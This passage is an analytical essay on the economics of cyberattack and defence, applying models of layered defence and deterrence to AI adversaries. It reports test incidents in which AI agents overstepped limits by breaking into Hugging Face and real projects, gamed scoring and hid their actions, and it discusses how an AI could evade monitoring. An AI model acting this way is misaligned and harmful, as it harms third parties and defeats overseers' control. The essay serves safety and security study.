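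AI also doesn't make criminals trust one another. Allodi's team spent months building a reputation to get back into RuMarket, and writing exploits faster would not have shortened that time. AI could reduce the need for trust if one person could use it to do the work of a whole gang. Hughes and colleagues call this possibility hypothetical, since they found almost no discussion of AI running the day-to-day business of cybercrime.

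The costs that have stayed high mainly protect against thieves. An AI adversary that only wanted a file or control of a server might not face them, so it would benefit more from the fall in other costs than a criminal who carries out the same attack for money.

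## Whether persistence defeats layered defences

Cheap attempts help an attacker who wants one particular target only if enough of them succeed. A hundred attempts will probably beat a single defence that fails one time in 50. But most organisations use layered defence, which requires an attacker to get past several separate defences, such as a firewall, a login and software that looks for unusual activity.

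### When every attempt starts afresh

Worms and other mass attacks repeat the same attempt, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI might make each attempt different. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated what would follow for layered defences. In his simplest model, n defences each fail with probability p, independently of one another. An attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n, so the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

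L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Six defences that each fail one time in ten let through one attempt in a million. A thousand attempts then have a 0.1% chance of producing a breach, and a million have a 63% chance. Three more defences of the same quality reduce the risk from a million attempts to 0.1%. The attacker has to make ten times as many attempts to offset each added defence.

The individual defences need not be good. If ten defences each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has about a 0.1% chance of getting past all ten. To keep the risk that low against five million attempts, the defender could add 17 more defences, or improve the original ten until each fails 11% of the time. However, many defences also slow down honest users.

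The calculation doesn't hold if one discovery opens several layers, as with Yudkowsky's seven keys stored on one disk that the attacker can read. If one attempt in 10,000 captures an administrator's password that opens everything, a thousand attempts have about a 10% chance of success, and adding more layers that accept the same password doesn't reduce that chance.

### When the attacker learns

An attacker who has guessed a password doesn't have to guess it again. In Lohn's model of an attacker who learns, each defence stays broken once he has beaten it, so he can work through them one at a time. If each attempt has a probability p of success, he fails (1 − p)/p times on average before beating a defence. When p is 5%, that is 19 failures, so each defence takes an average of 20 attempts and 15 defences take about 300. If he had to beat all 15 in the same attempt, he would need about 3 × 10^19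 attempts on average.

Against this attacker, layers only buy time, and the defender has to use it to notice him. Let u be the chance that an attempt escapes notice. Lohn gives the chance that a whole campaign succeeds before the defender notices as

u^(n(1−p)/p)

With 15 defences, 19 failures for each and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that a campaign goes undetected is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of 100,000 campaigns succeeds is about 4.4%, which matches Lohn's figure of less than 5%.

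A weaker defence does far worse. With only five defences, 100 campaigns have a 54% chance of producing a breach. With 15 defences but a detection rate of 1%, the chance is more than 99%.

Lohn's formula understates the risk because it uses the average number of failures. Some campaigns are lucky and break a defence in two or three attempts, which gives the defender little chance to notice them. These lucky campaigns account for most of the successes. With d as the chance of detection, the exact probability that a defence falls before the defender notices the attacker is

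p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

In Lohn's example, a campaign has about a 51% chance of getting past each defence, so about one campaign in 22,000 gets past all 15. With 100,000 campaigns, a breach is almost certain. The table compares the two calculations for defences that take an average of 20 attempts to break.

| Defences | Detection rate | Campaigns | Risk of a breach, using averages | Risk of a breach, allowing for luck |
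|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | 100,000 | 4% | 99% |
| 22 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 30 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 10% | 100,000 | 0.000001% | 1% |
| 15 | 5% | 100 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 5% | 100 | 54% | 97% |
| 15 | 1% | 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction, because seven extra defences bring the risk back below 5%. But the number of defences needed for safety depends heavily on the details of the model, so 15 is not a reliable target.

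For a single persistent attacker, the number of campaigns is the number of times he can come back after the defender removes him. Few human attackers could start 100,000 campaigns against one target. An attacker who returns 100 times has a 0.4% chance of getting past 15 defences and a 97% chance of getting past five.

### Repair and shared knowledge

These results depend on the defender removing the attacker, working out from the logs which defences he broke, and repairing them all. If the defender removes him but repairs nothing, he resumes where he left off and gets past all 15 defences after about 14 removals on average. With full repair, he would need about 22,000 campaigns.

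Most real repairs fall between these extremes. A firm can reset a stolen password in minutes, but it can't easily undo what an intruder has learned about its network's layout. The model leaves out one advantage for the defender. A repair prompted by one attacker may also shut out others who had found the same weakness.

Lohn also assumes that campaigns don't share what they learn, because attackers would fear defenders listening in and fixing the weaknesses. That is plausible for rival criminals, but copies of one AI system pursuing the same goal would have more reason to share. If one copy passed on a stolen password before the defender noticed, the next copy would start with that defence already broken. A hundred campaigns would then be more like one long campaign than a hundred independent ones.

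### AI attacks on a simulated company network

Lohn chose his numbers for illustration. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, provides some evidence about how far real AI systems get. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as stealing data from a protected internal database, which requires the model to find and exploit weaknesses, steal login details and move from one machine to another.

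AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

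If each run independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five runs and 97% in ten. At 60% per run, three runs give a 94% chance. An attacker who can easily start again therefore doesn't need a reliable model. But the rates are uncertain. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the difference between three and six successes in ten could be due to luck.

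More effort within a single run also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models on the two simulations, found that multiplying a run's computing power by a given factor added about the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of a limit.

But the model began with access to the network, and the simulation had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In July, AISI noted that its simulations still lacked these features.

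Even modest detection could make a large difference. Suppose a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the model at each of the 32 steps. The model would go unnoticed through all of them only 19% of the time, so a 30% chance of success would fall to about 6%. The chance of at least one success in ten runs would then be 45% instead of 97%, and lower still if the defender made repairs between runs.

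### A harder network, still without defenders

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

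AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy simulation in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one further run cut short by a technical fault.

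How the models worked matters as much as their score. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's account of how the models formed hypotheses, tested them and "combined what they learned across systems". The models were much closer to Lohn's attacker who learns than to one who repeats independent guesses.

The test made the attack easier in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off. An error in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network ran automated protection on individual computers, but it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents.

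Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same point about the missing defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports him saying that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. So a firm that relies on its software settings and has nobody watching for intruders has little reason to be reassured by the result.

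### Whose speed matters

The time each attack took gives a rough idea of what a security team could have done. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, at a cost of $429 and $168. In another of Lohn's models, the defender has a constant chance per hour of finding the intruder, and the intruder escapes notice with probability

e^(−λτn)

where λ is the rate of detection, τ is the time the attacker needs for each defence and n is the number of defences. The product τn is the length of the whole attack.

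Suppose a team takes 24 hours on average to find such an intruder. It would miss a 42.6-hour attack 17% of the time and a 15.4-hour attack 53% of the time, so the newer model's speed would triple its chance of escaping notice. A team that takes four hours on average would miss the 15.4-hour attack 2% of the time, but it would still miss an attack as short as the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, 27% of the time.

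If AI makes attack and detection faster by the same factor, the chance that a given attack succeeds stays the same, although the attacker can make more attacks in a year. Speeding up only one side has a much larger effect. With ten defences, an attack succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts if the defender takes as long on average to find an intruder as the attacker takes to break one defence. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the success rate rises to about once in 150 attempts.

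Lohn doesn't predict which side will gain speed. He points out that computers already do many parts of an attack quickly, such as scanning a network, and that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can also slow attackers by limiting file transfers, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before an attacker does. During a two-week project on a test version of its own research platform, AISI used several models to look for faulty settings. Its staff found and fixed several problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. The results don't show how many flaws remained.

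### When faster discovery and repair deter an attack

A defender who finds and repairs flaws quickly enough may make an attack not worth starting. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) treat the problem as a race to find a flaw. The defender first chooses how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. They had in mind attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the race could also describe attacks on other software.

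The defender finds flaws at rate m and, if the attacker gets in first, repairs the damage at rate μ. Each unit of the attacker's effort costs c and finds flaws at rate r, and he gains v for every unit of time that he keeps his access. If he makes a very small effort, each unit of it has roughly an r/m chance of winning the race, and winning is worth v/μ on average. The attack is therefore not worth starting if

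m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Suppose a unit of an attacker's effort costs $1,000 and finds flaws at a rate of one a month, and access is worth $4,000 a month. The attacker stays away if the defender's monthly rate of finding flaws, multiplied by the monthly rate of repairing breaches, is at least 4. If the defender takes a month on average to find a flaw and another month to repair a breach, the product is 1 and the attacker succeeds half the time. If the defender halves both times, both rates double, the product rises to 4 and the attacker stays away.

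If AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort from $1,000 to $10, the threshold rises to 400, so the defender has to find flaws and repair breaches ten times faster, in about a day and a half each. Haigh's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days fits this result.

A partial improvement in defence can lead the attacker to try harder. If effort costs $250 a unit and repair takes a month, raising the rate of discovery from one a month to four increases the attacker's best effort from three units to four. His chance of success still falls, from 75% to 50%. He gives up only when discoveries reach 16 a month.

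Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves, so the best choice can be to accept some successful attacks, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of a single firm. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples with very cheap attacks, the defender did best to invest only in faster repair and spend nothing extra on discovery. Compared with a defender who could invest only in discovery, this cut the expected time under attack from 0.79 to 0.30 units and the total cost by 38%. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from real attacks.

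Quick repair deters only an attacker who needs lasting access. Someone who wants to copy one file may have everything he needs within minutes. If his gain comes all at once, the repair rate doesn't affect whether he is deterred, and defenders can deter him only by finding the flaw first. If the cost of his effort then falls a hundredfold, they have to find flaws a hundred times faster rather than ten.

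### Whether a defender can ever finish

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing flaws eventually closes them all. If there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given one that still works, the chance that some attack remains after t rounds is at most

N × (1 − ε)^t

With 10,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each in a round, about 1,220 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remains. With a million possible attacks, a hundred times as many, it would take about 1,680 rounds, which is only about 38% more.

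The process is much faster when one repair stops a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round tests one at random. If every attack needs its own repair, stopping them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If they fall into ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

These results hold only if every repair works, no later change undoes it, and the list of attacks is fixed. When a system keeps gaining features, new attacks keep appearing. The defender may eventually block each one, but at any given moment some may still work. A persistent attacker will look for these, including the ones a mass attacker might never find.

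### When AI defences draw more attack

Spending on defence can also change what is worth attacking. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose AI both strengthens his attacks against any target and undermines the defender's AI, for example by learning to evade a detection system. The second use is worthless against a defender without AI, so buying AI defences gives the attacker a new reason to invest.

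A simplified version of Bono's formula shows the effect. Suppose a breach is worth $1 million to the attacker and has a probability of 1/(2 + D), where D is the strength of the AI defence. The attacker can pay to halve D.

| Strength of AI defence (D) | Chance of a breach | Chance after the attacker halves D | Value of halving D to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | $83,000 |
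| 8 | 10% | 17% | $67,000 |
| 20 | 5% | 8% | $38,000 |

If halving D costs $50,000, the attacker pays for it when D is 2 or 8. He doesn't pay when there is no AI defence, or when the defence is so strong that half of it still stops most attacks. Even when the attacker pays to halve D, the defender is safer than with no AI defence, though less safe than he might have expected when he bought it.

The fall at high levels of defence depends on how easily the attacker can undermine that defence. If the same $50,000 removed nine-tenths of D instead of half, it would be worth about $205,000 to him even when D was 20. Bono finds that in such cases both sides keep spending heavily.

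Organisations also have many systems to defend, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If a security team has a fixed amount of attention and examines each system separately, every additional system weakens the defence of the others. Linking the alerts helps, because a strange login on one system can explain a strange file transfer on another. Bono divides the effect of an extra unit of attacking AI on the risk of a breach by the effect of an extra unit of defensive AI. If this ratio is 0.2 for one system, it rises to 2 for ten systems without linked alerts, which favours the attacker. With fully linked alerts, it stays at 0.2. Linking them halfway brings it down to about 0.36, which is most of the benefit of linking them fully.

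An attacker who values one target very highly may keep attacking it even when linked alerts make complex attacks too risky. Bono expects him to switch to a simpler attack on a single system, which leaves fewer clues to connect. This still helps the defender, because the simpler attack is less powerful.

### Which conditions favour each side

A persistent attacker does best when he can practise where the defender can't see him. Every attempt in Lohn's model takes place on the live system, but an attacker can buy many security products and test them on his own machines. Suppose ten of the 15 defences are standard products and he learns to beat them this way. He then has to risk being noticed on only five, and his chance of completing a campaign rises from one in 22,000 to one in 28. AI makes this practice cheaper.

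An attacker also benefits when one stolen credential opens several layers, when he needs only brief access, and when defenders remove intruders without fixing what let them in. A small firm that has bought good software but has nobody to read its alerts is vulnerable in several of these ways.

The defender does best when the attacker has to make many attempts on a monitored system, and when each detection leads to a full repair. Defences specific to one organisation help, because the attacker can't practise against them elsewhere. Required pauses for human approval also help, because they give a slower defender time to notice something wrong.

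An AI adversary could be in either position. If it ran on its developer's computers, it might have to make its attempts under the developer's monitoring, and the developer could pause it or change its surroundings after a failure. If it had obtained a copy of the monitoring software, or unmonitored computing power, it could practise first and make far fewer attempts that the developer could see.

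## Whether an AI adversary has a budget and something to lose

A weak defence can still hold if the attacker gives up before he beats it. A criminal gives up when he runs out of money, finds easier victims or fears arrest. An AI adversary can't go to prison and usually doesn't spend its own money, so the condition that an attack must be profitable doesn't apply to it in the usual form, though other limits may take its place.

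### What the economic terms mean for an AI

Each factor a thief weighs has a rough counterpart for an AI. Opportunity cost here means the value of whatever else the attacker could do with the same time.

| Term | For a thief | For an AI adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Money | A high score on a task, or any other end it pursues |
| Cost | Tools, servers and helpers | Computing time, which somebody else usually pays for |
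| Opportunity cost | Other victims he could rob | Whatever else it could achieve in the same run |
| Loss on being caught | Prison and lost income | Shutdown, retraining or tighter restrictions |

On this mapping, an attempt is worth making if

p·G > O + q·L

where p is the chance of success, G is the value of success, O is the opportunity cost, q is the chance of being caught and L is the loss that follows. The price of computing doesn't appear because the AI doesn't pay it. Price matters only if it leads the person who does pay to end the run. The formula doesn't assume that an AI has feelings about success or shutdown, only that its behaviour varies with the chance of each, as a chess program's moves vary with the chance of winning.

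Suppose an AI gets one point for completing a task and has a 30% chance of doing so honestly. A forbidden shortcut has a 5% chance of working, but trying it would use up so much of the run that the honest chance would fall to 20%. On average, the AI would lose 0.1 points from the honest route and gain 0.05 from the shortcut, so the shortcut isn't worth trying.

If the task is impossible to complete honestly, the AI gives up nothing by trying the shortcut, and only the risk of being caught can deter it. If the shortcut has a 20% chance of being caught and otherwise succeeds, the loss from being caught would have to be at least four times the gain from success. If the AI gives no weight to being caught, any shortcut with some chance of working is worth trying. Herley's exception for free attacks can therefore apply even when computing is expensive.

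### Arguments for and against a limit

Every run of an AI model has a finite budget. Developers measure the computing it uses in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they have their own reasons not to pay for endless attempts.

An AI with plans beyond a single run might also be more cautious than a criminal, because a thief can return to crime after prison, while an AI that is permanently shut down can't pursue anything again. Suppose an AI expects to gain 1,000 units of value in future, and a forbidden action would gain it one more unit but carry a 1% risk of permanent shutdown. The expected loss from that risk is ten units, so the AI does better to hold back.

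This caution depends on how much the AI still expects to gain. If the developer is about to replace it and it expects only 50 more units, the same risk means an expected loss of half a unit, and the action is worthwhile. The AI with 1,000 units at stake is cautious but not obedient. It would act if the risk fell to 0.05%, so it might behave well only until it found a gap in the monitoring.

One argument against any such limit is that many copies of an AI can run at once. If a hundred copies pursue the same goal and the developer stops one, the other 99 can continue. Penalizing one copy therefore deters the group very little, unless catching one leads the developer to stop them all.

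Training may also leave an AI indifferent to being caught. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that uses forbidden means gets the same reward if nobody notices. Training gives the model a reason to avoid being caught only if being caught lowers its reward.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and submit a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

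OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

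The agents were seeking information rather than money. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as hoping to learn about the program that would score their work, and 89 as hoping to find solutions or records of other attempts. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

The attack could hardly have helped the agents. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to find a way around this check, but there was no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags. Thieves also misjudge their prospects, but a thief pays for his mistakes and eventually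 runs out of money, whereas OpenAI paid for the agents' mistake.

Opportunity cost may help explain which agents got involved. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. An agent with an impossible task gave up nothing by trying something forbidden. But OpenAI also found that agents with larger computing budgets were more likely to join the board, so agents stuck on hard tasks may have just had more time to find it.

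Some agents explicitly weighed risks against gains. One considered experimenting on the scoring program just before submitting its work. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%, so it dropped the idea. After another agent's run ended during a similar experiment, other agents warned against repeating the experiment.

Agents with little to lose took more risks. Organisers on the message board looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. They also pressed agents that seemed to have already disqualified themselves to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. One agent that still had a large budget concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

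Such a sacrifice makes sense if agents count one another's success as a gain. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its task, and a destructive experiment would forfeit that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the group would lose 0.05 passes and gain three. A human thief has little reason to go to prison to help strangers steal more.

### What the attack cost and what stopped it

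OpenAI kept the size of the agents' budgets confidential, so the cost of the attack is unknown. Many agents ran for several days, and many of their records contain millions of tokens. As a rough guide, a typical successful run of AISI's hardest simulation cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 700 runs would cost about $300,000. A criminal gang that spent this much and got nothing it could use would struggle to try again. OpenAI had already decided to pay for the runs as part of its tests, so using them for an attack cost the agents nothing extra.

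Budgets limited each agent but not the whole campaign. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That second agent then directed work by hundreds of agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found access keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to get back into one of OpenAI's systems. A campaign can therefore outlast any one run if agents can leave their results where others will find them.

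Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main organisers. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents hadn't mentioned so many budgets running out at once. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. There is no sign that the agents gave up because the attack had become too expensive or they feared punishment.

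OpenAI did not notice related activity on its own systems until 19 July. It connected this activity to the attack and stopped the tests the next day. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. That model's loss from being caught was therefore nearly total, but it came 12 days after the attack ended.

The agents had lost far less from earlier discoveries. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

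The q in the formula therefore has to be the chance that somebody both notices and acts. If a monitor catches 90% of forbidden actions but staff intervene in only a third of the cases it catches, q is 30%. Lohn's model of layered defence likewise assumes that the defender removes an attacker after detecting them. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

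### Which penalties the agents responded to

The agents did respond to one penalty, disqualification by the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In every case they saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the scoring program, not people. Agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they very rarely mentioned being caught by a person.

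Training may explain this. OpenAI found that an agent had once copied an answer it wasn't supposed to see and earned a reward for it, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Automated scoring had affected the models' rewards throughout training, but a later investigation by staff had not. An agent that had learned only from its rewards would therefore take the scoring into account but not the possibility that staff might investigate later.

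A penalty can change an AI's behaviour without preventing the violation, because it deters only if hiding the violation is harder than complying. The threat of disqualification led many of the agents to look for ways to hide what they had done, much as a higher fine may lead a smuggler to build a better hiding place.

A few agents held back for other reasons. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, although that agent was probably taking part in the attack. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and no agent tried to warn a human.

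### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, AISI had a similar, smaller incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on one of two simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
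|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one Mythos 5 run in five included such an action, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one agent pursuing a single line of activity. Agents in later runs also reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

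In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent made its earlier activity look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The volunteer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of the 19 actions.

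A human fraudster who is exposed can lose a reputation that takes months to build, like the one Allodi's team needed on RuMarket. The agent could easily take a new name, so being caught by one person gave it little reason to stop. However, the people it needed to convince gave little weight to its invented supporters.

Unsanctioned activity went on from 25 to 28 July, until AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) summarises AISI's technical findings. According to the comment, none of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned behaviour solved the challenge, because people were vigilant, websites had defences, and some agents used up their token budgets.

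In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. In others, it took unsanctioned action even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain what happened. In those runs, the agent's opportunity cost was not zero, unless it had misjudged its chances of succeeding as intended.

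### Persistent about ends, opportunistic about means

In both cases, the agents resembled both persistent and opportunistic attackers. They pursued one goal for days, as a persistent attacker would. But they had no particular interest in Hugging Face or the volunteer's software project. They chose these targets as possible ways to get a better score, and switched when they found something more promising. At OpenAI, the share of agents on the message board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read the company's files.

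An AI can therefore persist in pursuing one goal while taking whichever route to it is easiest. The economic argument still helps to predict the route. Suppose an agent wants a file and has 40 hours of computing left. It could reach the file through a careless user in five hours, through a contractor in 15, or by attacking the file's owner directly in 60. It goes through the user. If the user becomes too careful to exploit within 40 hours, the agent goes through the contractor instead. If the contractor's defences then improve until they would take 50 hours to beat, the agent can't reach the file within its budget.

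The time each route takes still determines which routes an attacker tries first and which it never tries. The worst-case threat model does not fit this agent as long as its time budget is fixed. If the agent can pass its work to a second agent with another 40 hours, all three routes become feasible again.

The user and the contractor can each send the agent elsewhere by becoming a slightly harder target, as they could with an ordinary thief, so basic precautions are worth having. The owner of the file can't divert the agent this way, because it will keep trying to get the file. The owner's safety depends partly on the user and the contractor, who may have little reason to spend money protecting somebody else's file. This is the same externality as in Varian's example of hijacked computers.

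Other parts of the argument don't apply to these agents. They didn't need to turn access into money, so the difficulty of cashing out protected nobody. Having little worth stealing didn't protect people either. The agent targeted a volunteer on a free software project because his approval would have been useful.

Careless people also lose some of the protection they get from a careful crowd, and their mistakes put the crowd at more risk. Florêncio and Herley's mass attacker makes no profit if most people take care, but an agent that needs only one way in can succeed through the least careful person it finds. At OpenAI, one agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset. If one user in 100,000 leaves such details in public, a site with a million users has ten sets exposed, and the care of the other 999,990 users doesn't stop an attacker from using them.

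### How far two incidents can be trusted

Both incidents happened during tests that made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. AISI had allowed internet access and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. The main model in OpenAI's test was a research prototype trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

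These conditions seem to matter a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. Some of those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. The economic terms don't explain this well, since asking a thief to stop wouldn't deter him. How much weight an AI gives its score relative to its instructions depends on how its developer trained it and set it up.

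The agents also may not have fully understood what they were doing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent in AISI's most serious case judged that the website it was using was probably real but seems to have thought the developers there were part of the test. An agent that believes it is in an exercise has less reason to worry about being caught, so its boldness may be weak evidence of how it would act if it knew the consequences were real.

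Evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than evidence about their actions. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand long records and six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reasons agents write down may also differ from what drives their behaviour.

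The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". Calculating how often such incidents happen would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

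The agents at OpenAI and AISI were all pursuing assigned tasks that ended with the run, so they had little future to protect. Their behavior can't show whether the prospect of permanent shutdown would deter an AI with long-term plans of its own. Such an AI might attack less often, but it would also have more reason to wait until nobody could detect it, and then it wouldn't appear in a record of detected incidents.
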